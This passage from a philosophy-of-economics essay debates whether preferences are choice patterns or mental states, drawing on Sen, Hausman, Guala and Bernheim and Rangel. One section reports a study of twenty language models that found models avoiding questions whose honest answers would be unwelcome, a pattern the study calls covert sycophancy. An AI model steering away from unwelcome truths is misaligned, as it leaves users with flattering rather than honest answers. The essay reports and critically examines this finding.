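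Beck answers that a functionalist can say her preference is the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, whether or not she is aware of it. Thoma had expected this reply and thinks this mental reading explains no more than the behavioural one. Beck then imagines an observer who sees her only on quiet mornings. "She always prefers coffee" fits everything he has seen, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism, which leads her to choose tea before meetings. Beck concludes that the mental reading tells us more than the behavioural one.

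His example works against economists who count only the choices someone has actually made. But Thoma's definition also covers what a person would choose. The woman in his example would choose tea before a meeting, so "she always prefers coffee" is false on Thoma's definition too. When the pattern includes every hypothetical choice, as Armstrong and Mindermann's policy does, behaviourists and functionalists will usually accept the same rankings. They still disagree about whether a ranking describes the choices or whatever produces them.

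### Sam and the wasabi

Most philosophers of economics reject behaviourism, and one of their two main reasons is that choices depend on beliefs. Beck borrows an example from Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam prefers wasabi will probably be wrong about what she eats next. Wolfgang Schwarz describes the reverse case, in which someone who prefers apples to bananas leaves an apple because she thinks it is made of wax. According to this objection, if preferences were nothing but patterns in choice, we could infer them from choices without knowing anyone's beliefs.

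Theories of consumer choice usually avoid the difficulty by assuming that shoppers know what they are buying. For other cases, Thoma uses beliefs only to describe the options. The description must match what the person believes about her options, provided that those beliefs are consistent with each other. It must also include any feature she perceives that affects her choices, meaning that in some situation she would choose differently if she thought it was missing. On this account, Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado, and an observer can safely predict that she will eat avocado again. The prediction requires some knowledge of her mind but not of her motives.

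Beck thinks Thoma has reintroduced motives under another name. Sam's belief that the paste is avocado affects her choice, and for Beck the obvious explanation is that she cares whether it is. The features that affect her choices are then the same ones that her preferences respond to. Philosophers had already proposed describing options by those features, so Beck argues that if Thoma's rule always picks out the same ones, she has only reworded their proposal.

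This is less damaging than Beck suggests. An observer can find out which features affect Sam's choices without a theory of why they do, for example by telling her what is in the bowl and seeing whether she still eats it. The result is a fact about her choices, and a behaviourist can use it even if the best explanation is that Sam cares about avocado.

Finding out what Sam believes is harder. She could have eaten the spoonful because she loves avocado and was wrong about what was in the bowl, or because she loves wasabi and was right. The observer has to ask her what she thought she was eating, or assume that she had read the label. Either way, he relies on something other than her choices. Thoma's reply therefore saves the definition of preference but not Gul and Pesendorfer's rule that only choices count as evidence. The philosopher Francesco Guala had objected that an earlier reply of this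 kind reintroduces the psychological concepts behaviourists wanted to eliminate. That is a serious problem for economists who adopted the definition to avoid psychology, but not for Thoma, who openly accepts this limited reference to the mind.

### Whether a pattern can explain a choice

The other main objection is that preferences can't cause choices if they are just patterns in choice. If preferring falafel is the same thing as choosing it, then "she chose falafel because she prefers it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Yet economists often use preferences to explain choices, and these explanations seem informative. The economist Ken Binmore accepts this consequence in his book *Rational Decisions* (2008). He considers it a fallacy to say that someone picks an option because it has more utility, since economists assign it more utility because she picks it.

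Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection relies on the wrong view of explanation. She recommends the unificationist view, on which we explain a fact by showing how it fits into a pattern with many others, and need not mention causes. In a 1949 passage that Thoma quotes, the economist Ian Little made a similar defence by comparing a consumer's ranking to a map of England. The map-maker works only from the terrain, but Little thought that the map still explains the terrain.

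Such an explanation can do more than restate the choice. Omar picks the sweetest dessert from any menu, so when he orders treacle tart, his order follows from a short rule that also covers every other menu. From that rule we can work out what he would have ordered if the tart had run out. The rule doesn't explain why he follows it, since he may love sugar or he may be testing sweet recipes for a friend. Thoma calls explanation by unification "thin", which seems fair.

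Beck does not directly answer the appeal to unification, but he criticises another defence that he also finds in Vredenburgh. This defence relies on the idea that one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Economists often assume that someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a coin toss that could win her coffee to one that could win her tea. A behaviourist might say that her choice of coffee causes her choice of the coffee bet.

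To test this, we would have to change the first choice and leave everything else alone. Beck mentions a scene in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* in which a lemonade seller reaches for his hat but keeps ending up with another one. Suppose someone tricks the coffee drinker in the same way, so that she ends up with tea. Whatever made her choose coffee has not changed, so it should still lead her to take the coffee bet. Beck argues convincingly that the two choices go together because they have a common cause, and that neither causes the other.

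A behaviourist can instead say that preferences link contexts to choices, and that the context is the cause. Beck tests this with an example from Guala. Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for a Christmas fair. Tony refuses because he thinks nobody else will give, and he is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give anyway. A behaviourist can distinguish them, since Tony would give if he expected his neighbours to, and Vince would not. But Beck asks why Tony's regret should be evidence of what he would do. If preferences are among the causes of choice, this is easy to explain, because his regret is evidence of what motivates him. A behaviourist could say that people who express regret tend to give when others do, but would have to leave the explanation to others.

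That correlation is enough to forecast next year's donations, but it doesn't identify what produced Tony's refusal. Beck concludes that economists should treat preferences as states that cause choices, although he would keep the methods for fitting utility functions to data. His arguments show that a pattern can't cause the choices that make it up, but not that an economist is wrong to call the pattern a preference, as long as she doesn't also cite it as a cause.

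### Nothing left to identify

Behaviourism seems to remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Thoma and Beck don't discuss the theorem, but its implication for their dispute is fairly clear. If Mira's preferences are patterns in her policy, an observer who knows the whole policy already knows all her preferences. If he then finds that any reward function is compatible with the policy, he hasn't overlooked anything about her.

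But this also means that Mira can hardly ever choose wrongly. The behaviourist's account of her resembles the greedy pair, in which she wants whatever she does and has no regret. But a greedy pair exists for every policy, however erratic, while a ranking exists only if the choices satisfy conditions such as the weak axiom. A behaviourist can therefore say that someone's choices are inconsistent and that she has no preference. With Thoma's rule, he can also say that Sam was wrong about what was on her spoon. He can't say that someone knew exactly what was on offer and picked what she wanted less, so he must say that Rubinstein and Salant's diner, who always takes the dish that makes her least happy, prefers salad.

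Some behaviourists may accept this, since they don't need the word "preference" to criticise people's choices. But their definition covers only economists' use of the word, so it doesn't answer the ordinary question of what Mira wants. The cafeteria director is asking that question when he decides which dessert to put first, and the theorem still applies to it. If an economist tells him Mira's behavioural preference, he still has to assume that she is better off with what she would choose, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

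### Cake, fruit or the first item

We can extend Thoma's point about coffee and tea to the dessert line, where Mira's consistency also depends on how a behaviourist describes her options. Suppose Mira takes the first dessert even when it costs a penny more than the other, so she isn't indifferent between them. The table shows how her choices look under four descriptions.

| Description of the options | When cake is first | When fruit is first | Consistent? | What would count as a violation |
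|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | Cake over fruit | Fruit over cake | No | These two lunches |
| Position | First item over second | First item over second | Yes | Taking the second item |
| Dessert and position | Cake in first place over fruit in second | Fruit in first place over cake in second | Yes | A different pick from the same line |
| Dessert, position and date | Monday's first cake over Monday's second fruit | Tuesday's first fruit over Tuesday's second cake | Yes | Nothing |

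If the observer includes the date in his description of each option, no option ever comes up twice, so Mira could choose anything on any day without contradicting herself. He can test whether she is consistent only after deciding which differences between options count. The more differences he counts, the more easily her choices pass the test and the less he can predict from them. If he counts the date, for example, he can't use her preference for cake on Monday to predict what she will choose on Wednesday.

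Thoma's rule would settle the matter by including a feature in the description of an option if the person perceives it and it affects her choice. If Mira notices which dessert comes first and takes it to save a few steps, position is part of the description and her choices are consistent. Oddly, the same choices become inconsistent if the order influences her without her noticing, because position is then left out. Under this rule, the director can't tell whether Mira has a behavioural preference just by watching the dessert line, because that doesn't show him what she notices.

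### Twenty language models

A behavioural definition is especially convenient when people disagree about whether the subject has a mind. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) applies one to twenty language models from ten providers, ranging in ability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It defines a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of tasks, partly to avoid the question of whether the models are conscious or feel pleasure.

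Most earlier studies only asked models what they preferred. In this one, each model had to do the task it picked, or at least begin it. The first experiment offered a choice between a short task and a version twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, while others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors.

In another experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions and chose which one in each pair to answer. The researchers took 180 of the 200 questions from the website Quora. They made the other 20, which they call "leisure" questions, to prompt the kind of writing that models produce when allowed to write about anything. A further experiment used 720 pairs of professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. The researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models had no information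 about this limit when they chose.

When tedious and creative tasks called for equally long outputs, the models generally picked the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, this difference had a correlation of 0.83 with general ability. Among the nine that did not reason first, the correlation was 0.58, which could more easily be due to chance.

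Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model. Wang and colleagues report preferences on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite type of question was usually more than 600 points, so it would pick the favourite about 97 times in 100. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 points lower on average because of this, or odds of about six to one against them. Among the professional tasks, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. The models agreed with each other more about types of question (median rank correlation 0.79) than about sectors (0.53).

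Some of the models behave rather like Mira. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever came first of two professional tasks by 257 to 1 when it otherwise ranked them equally. Wang and colleagues vary the order at random, fit a statistical model in which each option has a score and one position gets a fixed bonus, and report the scores without the bonus as the preferences. Their statistical model is a noisy version of the planner that adds 1.5 to whichever dessert comes first. If the statistical model is right, the researchers can estimate the scores and the bonus from the data, but they have to decide for themselves that the scores are preferences and the bonus is a bias.

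When the researchers measure consistency, they instead leave in the effect of position and count how often a model's choices go in a circle. On the questions, more capable models had fewer circles, with a correlation of −0.67. On the professional tasks, a similar trend shrank to −0.25 when the researchers left out the models with the strongest position bias, which could easily be chance. They prefer the results for all the models, because choices that go in circles are incoherent whatever the cause. That is true if the options are tasks, but Llama 3.3 70B would look extremely consistent if the options were "first task" and "second task".

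Wang and colleagues conclude that language models have strong and stable revealed preferences, many of which the models' training objectives don't easily explain. They had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they could not test where the preferences come from. They acknowledge that the models may be responding to other features that correlate with the ones they labelled. They take no position on whether the models have experiences or moral status.

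Some of their terms imply more than the definition covers. They use "covert sycophancy" for models' avoidance of questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The term suggests a motive, but the models could make the same choices for another reason. They also give AI welfare as one reason for studying what models prefer. The experiments show that many models will avoid alphabetising a long list if they can, but we would need to know more about the models than their choices to conclude that the work is bad for them.

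## The view that preferences are states of mind

Most philosophers of economics think that a preference is something in a person's mind and that her choices are only evidence of it. Dietrich and List call this view mentalism. Part of the case for it is that a preference can't just be a pattern in someone's choices, because choices depend on beliefs as well as wants, and a pattern can't cause the choices that make it up. Mentalists disagree about what kind of mental state a preference is.

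The economist Amartya Sen made many of the early arguments that preferences are states of mind. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he objected that economists who define preference in terms of choice can no longer distinguish the two, and that inferring preferences from choices makes sense only if there is something for the choices to reveal.

### One ranking with four jobs

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen complained that economists give each person a single ranking and use it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done, and what she actually does (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He wrote that someone who had no use for the differences between these "must be a bit of a fool".

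Sen's main example is the difference between sympathy and commitment. Suppose two women sign the same petition against torture. One signs because reading about torture makes her ill. The other feels no worse for reading about it, but she thinks torture is wrong and wants to help stop it. Sen says the first acts from sympathy and the second from commitment. Their signatures look the same, but if the campaign succeeds, only the first woman will feel better. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the two differ in the reason a person acts, not in whether she expects to gain. Sen accepted that choices alone can't show how common commitment is. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his view that economists would also need "introspection and discussion".

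The economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one for her ethical preferences and one for her subjective preferences. Sen thought this was an improvement, but the two rankings don't settle what she will do when they conflict. He suggested that people also rank their rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who likes lamb better than a vegetarian dish but wishes she liked the vegetarian dish better, and may order it for that reason. Her order tells a restaurant how much to cook, but a friend who wants to make her a birthday dinner has to decide which of her rankings to go by.

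### Declining the last apple

Sen also denied that an observer can tell from choices alone whether someone is consistent. Suppose a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or go without. She goes without, because taking it would be rude. If there had been a second apple, she would have taken the first. She therefore chooses going without over the apple in one case and the apple over going without in the other, which violates the weak axiom.

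Her choices have the same structure as those of the diner who takes pasta from a menu of fish, pasta and salad, but fish when the salad has run out. Each of them changes her mind when an option she wasn't going to take disappears. The guest seems sensible and the diner confused only because we know the guest's reason. The diner may have one too. Perhaps she suspects that a kitchen with no salad left is using old vegetables in the pasta sauce. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that nobody can determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

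A behaviourist can answer that "an apple" and "the last apple" are different options, just as cake in first place and cake in second place can be treated as different desserts. Thoma's rule for describing options allows this, because the guest notices how many apples are left and this affects her choice. The example therefore doesn't refute the behavioural definition of preference. It is a stronger objection to the idea that the weak axiom is a test of rationality, because an observer needs to know something about the guest's manners before he can apply the axiom.

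Dietrich and List discuss a similar guest, who takes the middle-sized apple of three but takes the smallest when the largest is gone. She may have a complicated ranking that depends on which other apples are available, or be following a rule of politeness, or want her hosts to think well of her. They argue that one explanation can be right and the others wrong even if all three predict the same choices, because her thoughts and experiences would be different under each. In practice, an observer could often find situations where the explanations predict different choices. For example, a guest who only wants approval should take the largest apple when nobody is looking.

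### Hausman's account

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks economists need only one concept of preference, that of a subjective total comparative evaluation. He set out this account in a 2012 book and defends it in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2024). On this account, a preference is comparative because it ranks options, whereas a person can want both tea and coffee without ranking them. It is subjective because it depends on her beliefs about the options. It is total because it takes account of everything she considers relevant to her choice. Jill might rank some holidays by how much she would enjoy them, and again by how much they would benefit her uncle. These are partial rankings. Her preference is her ranking once she has taken everything into account, though it may still be hasty or ill-informed.

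On this account, the woman who signs the petition out of commitment prefers to sign it, because her moral convictions help determine the ranking. People don't usually talk this way. Someone who says "I'd prefer to stay at home, but I promised to come" treats her promise as conflicting with her preference. Hausman knows he is departing from ordinary usage, and thinks economists may do so if they are clear about it. They gain a simple theory in which preferences, beliefs and the available options together determine what a person does.

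Hausman disagrees with Sen that economists commonly use "prefers" to mean "is better off with". Abigail can, without contradiction, want the Republicans to win the Senate while correctly believing that a Democratic Senate would be better for her. But this gap between preference and welfare limits how much Hausman's kind of preference can help the cafeteria director. Even if the director could see Mira's total ranking, he would still have to work out how much of it concerned her own good.

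In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman allowed that we can infer someone's preferences from her choices with little difficulty once we know her beliefs. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, objects that knowing her beliefs isn't enough. Suppose an investor wants the highest return and believes that a fund holding soybeans will earn more than an equally risky mutual fund. She buys the mutual fund anyway, because she makes a slip or an emotion takes over at the last moment. An observer who knew exactly what she believed would wrongly conclude that she prefers lower returns.

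One could insist that she must have expected more from the mutual fund. Berneman replies that we could then discover her beliefs only from what she chose, so we could never hold them fixed while inferring her preferences. He adds "efficacy" to the list of things that lie between a preference and a choice, and doubts that anyone could complete the list. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, an observer who knows a person's beliefs knows only part of her planner. Hausman treats the link between preference and choice as an idealisation with many exceptions, so he can accept the investor as one of them, but then an observer needs some way of recognising the exceptions.

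### Cats and committees

Dietrich and List argue that economists are already committed to the existence of mental states, even if they deny it. Economists' best theories of decision-making refer to preferences and beliefs. In other sciences, researchers accept that something exists if their best theory couldn't be true without it. The standard theory of particle physics, for instance, required the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one. If economics is a normal science, economists should take the same attitude to preferences unless they have specific reasons to doubt their theories.

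An economist might say that her theory contains only a mathematical ranking, not a mental state. Dietrich and List, who are functionalists, reply that a ranking represents something mental if its role in the theory is to direct the agent's actions.

The exception for doubtful theories is larger than Dietrich and List suggest. Hausman, who is on their side, says there are plenty of counterexamples to the axioms of the standard theory. People can't compare everything, they sometimes rank things in circles, and they settle for what is good enough. Engineers who calculate how water flows through a pipe treat the water as continuous, although they know it consists of molecules. An economist could likewise use complete rankings while knowing that people don't have them. The argument therefore gives her some reason to think that people have states that guide their choices, but much less reason to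 think that those states resemble textbook rankings. Dietrich and List do allow that a theory may greatly simplify the mental states it describes.

Dietrich and List also distinguish the mind from the brain. When a cat walks into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can explain this by saying that it wants to eat and believes there is food there. We could try to trace the signals from its nose to its legs instead, but the explanation would be hopelessly complicated, and we would have to start again if the owner took the food to the living room. They conclude that Gul and Pesendorfer were right to resist replacing economics with brain science. They think this supports at most a "brainless economics", which can still refer to what people want and believe.

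In *Preferences* (2019), Guala rejects both the behavioural and the mental interpretation. He holds that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causal bases. Fragility is also a disposition with different causal bases, since a wine glass and a dry leaf both break easily but for different physical reasons. In his example, Vincent and Tony both go to the restaurant Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather go to Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They behave alike but have different dispositions, so the preference isn't simply the behaviour. It needn't be a state of a human mind either, since a committee can also be disposed to pick one candidate over another, and the causes of its disposition are quite unlike what goes on in Tony's head.

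Hausman accepts this criticism. He now says that his account covers only human preferences, while Guala's also covers committees, animals and robots. Guala's position is close to functionalism, because functionalists also think different mechanisms can play the same role. They call whatever plays that role mental and he doesn't, but this difference may be mostly a matter of wording. The twenty language models in the experiments by Wang and colleagues could have preferences on Guala's account whether or not they have experiences.

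### Outcomes nobody can choose

Rubinstein and Salant think economists need the concept of mental preferences because economists want to say which outcomes are better for people. One of their arguments is about a person whose choices consistently minimise her own happiness. Another comes from game theory and doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed to meet but forgot to say where, so each must choose between the park and the station. Both would most like to meet in the park, next to meet at the station, and least to miss each other. If each expects the other at the station, they will both go there, and neither could do better by going to the park alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Meeting in the park is another equilibrium, and it is better for both of them.

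Nothing Ana and Ben do in the game reveals which meeting they prefer. Ana's choices can show that she would go to the park if Ben were at the park and to the station if he were at the station. She never gets to choose between the two meetings, because she can't decide where Ben goes. The table gives two possible accounts of what she wants.

| Where they go | Score for Ana if she prefers meeting in the park | Score for Ana if she prefers meeting at the station |
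|---|---|---|
| Both to the park | 2 | 0 |
| Both to the station | 1 | 1 |
| Ana to the park, Ben to the station | 0 | 0 |
| Ana to the station, Ben to the park | 0 | −2 |

In the right-hand column, Ana dislikes the park, but she would hate to leave Ben there alone. Let p be the probability she assigns to Ben being in the park. If she prefers meeting in the park, going there is worth 2p to her and going to the station is worth 1 − p, so she goes to the park when p is more than one third. If she prefers meeting at the station, going to the park is worth 0 and going to the station is worth (1 − p) − 2p, or 1 − 3p, so she again goes to the park when p is more than one third. She therefore makes the same choice on both accounts, wherever she believes Ben is.

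Economists call an outcome Pareto-inefficient if another outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. This is about their least controversial standard for judging outcomes, and Rubinstein and Salant point out that it already relies on comparisons like the one between the two meetings. An economist could try to avoid such comparisons by saying that inefficient outcomes are merely unstable, since everyone would support a change. Rubinstein and Salant reply that the change usually requires other people to act differently, so a person's support for it may not show up in anything she can choose.

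A behaviourist can ask what Ana would choose if she could send both of them to the same place. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, finds it acceptable to define the scores in a game by such hypothetical choices, but notes that this definition gives us no way of finding out what anyone actually prefers. Sometimes the hypothetical choice doesn't make sense. In a case Lehtinen borrows from Hausman, Darcy most wants Elizabeth to accept his proposal, but he would rather not propose than be refused. Elizabeth would refuse, and if Darcy knows this he won't propose, so an observer might conclude that he doesn't want to marry her. We can't settle the question by imagining that he decides her answer, because it would then no longer be hers.

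So the argument succeeds against economists who recognise only actual choices. Thoma also counts hypothetical choices, and the argument works against her only in cases like Darcy's, where giving someone control would change the outcome. Hausman's more general reply to her is that a hypothetical choice is a prediction rather than a choice. To make that prediction, we have to credit the person with a present disposition to choose one thing if she came to believe that she could, and he regards such a disposition as already a mental preference.

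Other people can also pressure someone to act a certain way in public. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), the economist Timur Kuran discusses a man who joins a riot against the government. The man trivially prefers rioting to not rioting, but this doesn't show that he wants a new government. He may have joined only because he thought it was dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Asking him what he thinks of the government while the other rioters are listening wouldn't help much either. The discussion that Sen recommended is therefore imperfect evidence too, and an observer has to judge when people feel free to say what they want.

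### Whether desires are specific enough

The main difficulty for mentalism, which Thoma raised with her coffee and tea example, is that people's ordinary desires are much less specific than the rankings economists use. As Hausman himself points out, whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet, and whether the ice cream is likely to drip on his suit. For his ranking never to change with the context, it would have to rank complete states of the world that differ in how much ice cream he eats, and nobody has attitudes to those.

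Hausman replies that independence from context is an idealisation, and that economists can use it safely when the differences it ignores don't matter. To predict what Thoma will drink, we may only need to distinguish mornings when she wants steady nerves from mornings when she doesn't. These descriptions are still coarse, and she may surprise us by having tea on a quiet morning because she has a sore throat. But this would equally surprise an economist who defines preferences by choices. He has observed only that she had coffee on one day and tea on another, so his evidence is no more fine-grained than her desires.

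That is a fair point about evidence, but Thoma's definition includes choices that nobody has observed. There may well be a fact about what someone would drink on a quiet morning with a sore throat and very little milk, even if she has never considered it. Hausman can say that she has a disposition to choose one drink in those circumstances, which doesn't require her to have thought about them. Thoma seems right that people have no thoughts this specific, but Hausman also seems right that they can have such specific dispositions. The remaining dispute is whether such a disposition should be called an evaluation.

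In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2024) argues that the best answers to questions about people's choices will mostly mention particular aspects and partial evaluations of the options. Hausman concedes something similar when he says total rankings are a very poor tool for understanding how people deliberate.

In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), the philosopher Erik Angner also criticizes the account, arguing that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference at all. He took Hausman to mean that people form their preferences by weighing every relevant consideration, which cognitive scientists have given good reason to doubt. Hausman admits that some of his wording encouraged this reading but says he never meant it. He thinks people can't do the enormous amount of weighing that complete and consistent rankings would require, and that they don't have such rankings. He now explains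 that calling a preference an evaluation only means that it is a ranking that influences choice, whether it comes from careful thought or a whim.

This answers Angner, but it leaves a rather thin notion of a mental state. A ranking that influences choice, whatever its source, is hard to tell apart from one of Guala's dispositions, except that Hausman reserves the word "preference" for people. A helper also most needs to know something else. The director wants to know whether Mira likes fruit, and has no use for her ranking of complete states of the world. Hausman's definition does not focus on coarse, partial attitudes such as liking fruit.

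### What the theorem means for mentalists

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't threaten the existence of mental preferences, because the proof concerns only what an observer can infer. Dietrich and List distinguish underdetermination from indeterminacy. In both, several theories fit all the evidence. In underdetermination, one theory is true but we can't tell which. In indeterminacy, there is no fact for the theories to be right or wrong about. A mentalist can say that Mira's case is one of underdetermination. She either likes fruit better or she doesn't, but we can't tell which from her lunches.

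Mentalists had long said that choices alone don't reveal preferences, so they might regard the theorem as support. But the theorem also affects their usual remedy, which is to collect other evidence. Dietrich and List mention verbal reports, psychological data and occasionally introspection. Mira's reports are already part of the policy that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows, so they help him only if he assumes that people are usually right about what they like and willing to admit it.

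Functionalists have a further argument, because they hold that a preference must help produce choices. The pair whose planner ignores its reward function therefore doesn't describe a preference. That is a good reason to reject the pair as an account of what Mira wants, but it doesn't show which reward function should replace it. To find out which preferences help produce her choices, an observer would need to know what goes on inside her head as well as what she does.

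All scientists rely on background theory to interpret what they observe, and Dietrich and List regard underdetermination as a routine problem. An astronomer using a telescope relies on optics, and nobody concludes from this that the stars are unknowable. Perhaps an observer of people needs a theory of decision-making in the same way. However, the astronomer can test her telescope by pointing it at a distant ship and then going to look at the ship. To test a theory of Mira's planner this way, we would need someone whose preferences we already knew.

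Early thermometer makers faced a similar difficulty. They couldn't check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, because they had no other way of measuring temperature exactly, but they could compare thermometers that worked on different principles. We can similarly compare what people choose, what they say they like, and what they will work to get. If these all agree, many explanations of people's choices as mistakes become implausible. The agreement doesn't count against the possibility that a person always pursues the opposite of what she wants, since she might also praise it and work hard for it.

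Armstrong pointed out that such a reversal matters to a helper but wouldn't matter to a physicist. That difference concerns how people use a theory more than how they support it. Logically, the observer's dependence on assumptions about Mira seems quite ordinary, and the assumption that people don't want the opposite of everything they pursue is about as safe as any background assumption. But the director needs a more specific assumption, about whether reaching for the first dessert expresses a want or interferes with one, and he has no theory of the mind as well tested as the astronomer's optics.

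## The view that welfare can be judged from choices without finding a hidden preference

Without a well-tested theory of Mira's mind, the director might do better to ignore what goes on in her head and look for where her choices agree. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) develops a method of this kind, which judges a person's welfare directly from her choices without trying to recover a preference behind them. Bernheim and Rangel write that choices are arguably a good guide "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

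### Rankings that no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel describe every decision by its menu and its frame, such as the order of the options, the time of day or the default. In what they call the unambiguous choice relation, one option ranks above another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the frame or the other options on the menu.

Suppose the cafeteria starts offering stale bread as well. Mira walks past it whenever cake or fruit is further along the line, and takes whichever of those two comes first. Cake and fruit both rank above bread, because she never takes bread when either is available. Neither ranks above the other, because she has taken each when she could have had the other. The director can conclude that Mira is better off with either one than with bread, but he still doesn't know which to put first.

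This result depends on treating the order as part of the frame, whereas a behaviourist might treat it as part of each option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if another person picks it for Mira, so its colour belongs to the option. But if the director hands her a plate, there is no dessert that she reaches first, so the order belongs to the frame. The test has a practical purpose, because if the act of choosing were part of every option, Mira's choices couldn't guide anyone who chose for her.

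The test works badly for people who care how they get things, such as a guest who takes the smaller slice of cake but would be happier if her host gave her the larger one.

### Why the relation never goes in a circle

If the rankings went in a circle, they would be useless to the director, because every dessert would be worse than some other. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by assuming that the person could face any finite collection of options as a menu in some frame, and that she always picks something.

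Suppose cake ranked above fruit, fruit above bread, and bread above cake. Mira couldn't pick anything from a menu of all three, because a higher-ranked food would always be available. This contradicts the second assumption. The same argument works for circles of any length.

However, the relation need not be transitive. Suppose a diner picks fish over pasta, pasta over salad, and salad over fish, but picks fish from a menu of all three. Fish ranks above pasta and pasta above salad, but neither fish nor salad ranks above the other, because she has picked each when the other was available.

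Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their criterion never overrules a choice, and that any criterion that ranks a pair theirs leaves unranked overrules at least one. A criterion overrules a choice if it implies that the person would have been better off with something else on the menu. Suppose another criterion ranks cake above fruit and the unambiguous choice relation does not. Mira must then have picked fruit at least once when cake was available, and the other criterion implies that she would have been better off with the cake.

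Never overruling a choice is attractive only if choices deserve that much respect. If a diner always chooses the dish that makes her least happy, the relation ranks the dishes backwards.

### How conflicting choices remove rankings

One day a colleague hurries Mira along, and she grabs the bread although there is cake further down the line. The relation no longer ranks cake above bread, however many times she has walked past the bread before. Further observations can remove rankings in this way but can't restore them. Rubinstein and Salant (2012) make this one of their main criticisms in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, pointing out that the relation typically ranks few pairs to begin with, and fewer as the data grow.

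Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with the obvious remedy of going by what Mira usually does and ignoring rare exceptions. First, there is no neutral way to count choices, because an observer can invent endless small variations on any frame. Second, a rare frame may be the one in which people decide best, for instance if it is the only one in which someone explains the options properly.

The same thing happens when an observer measures welfare in money. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) imagines a man who has two football tickets. The lowest price at which he would sell them varies between $50 and $60, depending on the frame. The method implies that using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him. Providing him with tickets would therefore be worthwhile at a cost of $45 but not at $70, and at $55 the method gives no answer. Studying him in more frames can widen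 this range but never narrow it.

Bernheim and Rangel's welfare criterion provably approaches the standard one as a person's choices become more consistent. It is therefore most informative about people with consistent choices, for whom economists least need a new method. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that competitive markets are efficient under almost any pattern of consumer behaviour, provided that every choice counts in judging welfare. This result offers limited reassurance, because an outcome is inefficient in their sense only if everyone's choices unambiguously favour some alternative, which happens less often when individuals' choices are less consistent.

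### Discarding misunderstood choices

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an observer to discard some choices. With fewer choices there are fewer contradictions, so the relation can rank more pairs. They think the best reason for discarding a choice is that the person misunderstood what was on offer. American visitors to London sometimes look left, see a clear road and step in front of a bus coming from the right. Stepping out does not show that they wanted to be hit, because they thought the road was clear.

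Defining a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preference would be circular, because the observer would need to know her preference to find the mistakes and her mistakes to find the preference. Bernheim avoids this by defining a choice as a mistake if the person misread her options, given the information she had, and would choose another available option in a setting where she read them correctly. Suppose Norma picks a yellow box over a red box of apples because she has forgotten that the yellow one contains pears. If she would pick the red box after looking inside both, her first choice was a mistake, and the observer doesn't need to know what she thought was in the yellow box to identify it.

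This requires much less than a full account of Mira's planner. Suppose the cake sits under a tall cover that hides whatever is behind it. When the cake comes first, Mira takes it without seeing the fruit. When the fruit comes first, she can see both and takes the fruit. If the director discards the lunches at which she couldn't see the fruit, fruit ranks above cake.

But this ranking may be wrong, because he has also discarded every lunch that could have contradicted it. Mira may have taken the fruit only because it was closer. He could check by moving the cover so that both desserts are in plain view. If she then takes whichever comes first, her choices again give no ranking, and he can't justify discarding any of them as the result of a misunderstanding.

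If the director excludes the lunches in the line because the order distracts her, he may be right, but he is making the kind of assumption about her planner that the method was supposed to avoid. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss someone who plans to save her money but later spends it. Some people would discard the later choice because temptation distorts it, while others would discard the earlier one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Her choices can't settle which view is right, and neither can asking her which choice to respect, since her answer is another choice made at a particular time and in a particular frame.

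Economists also disagree about how much evidence of misunderstanding an observer needs. Bernheim discusses a study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft, who found that shoppers buy less when the price tag includes sales tax than when it is added at the till. They treated the purchases made without tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim objects that their survey showed shoppers knew about the tax. He suggests that a tag that mentions tax might instead make people think about handing money to the government, which changes how they feel about the purchase. If the observer accepts his objection, both sets of purchases count and the method yields a range of answers; otherwise it yields a single answer.

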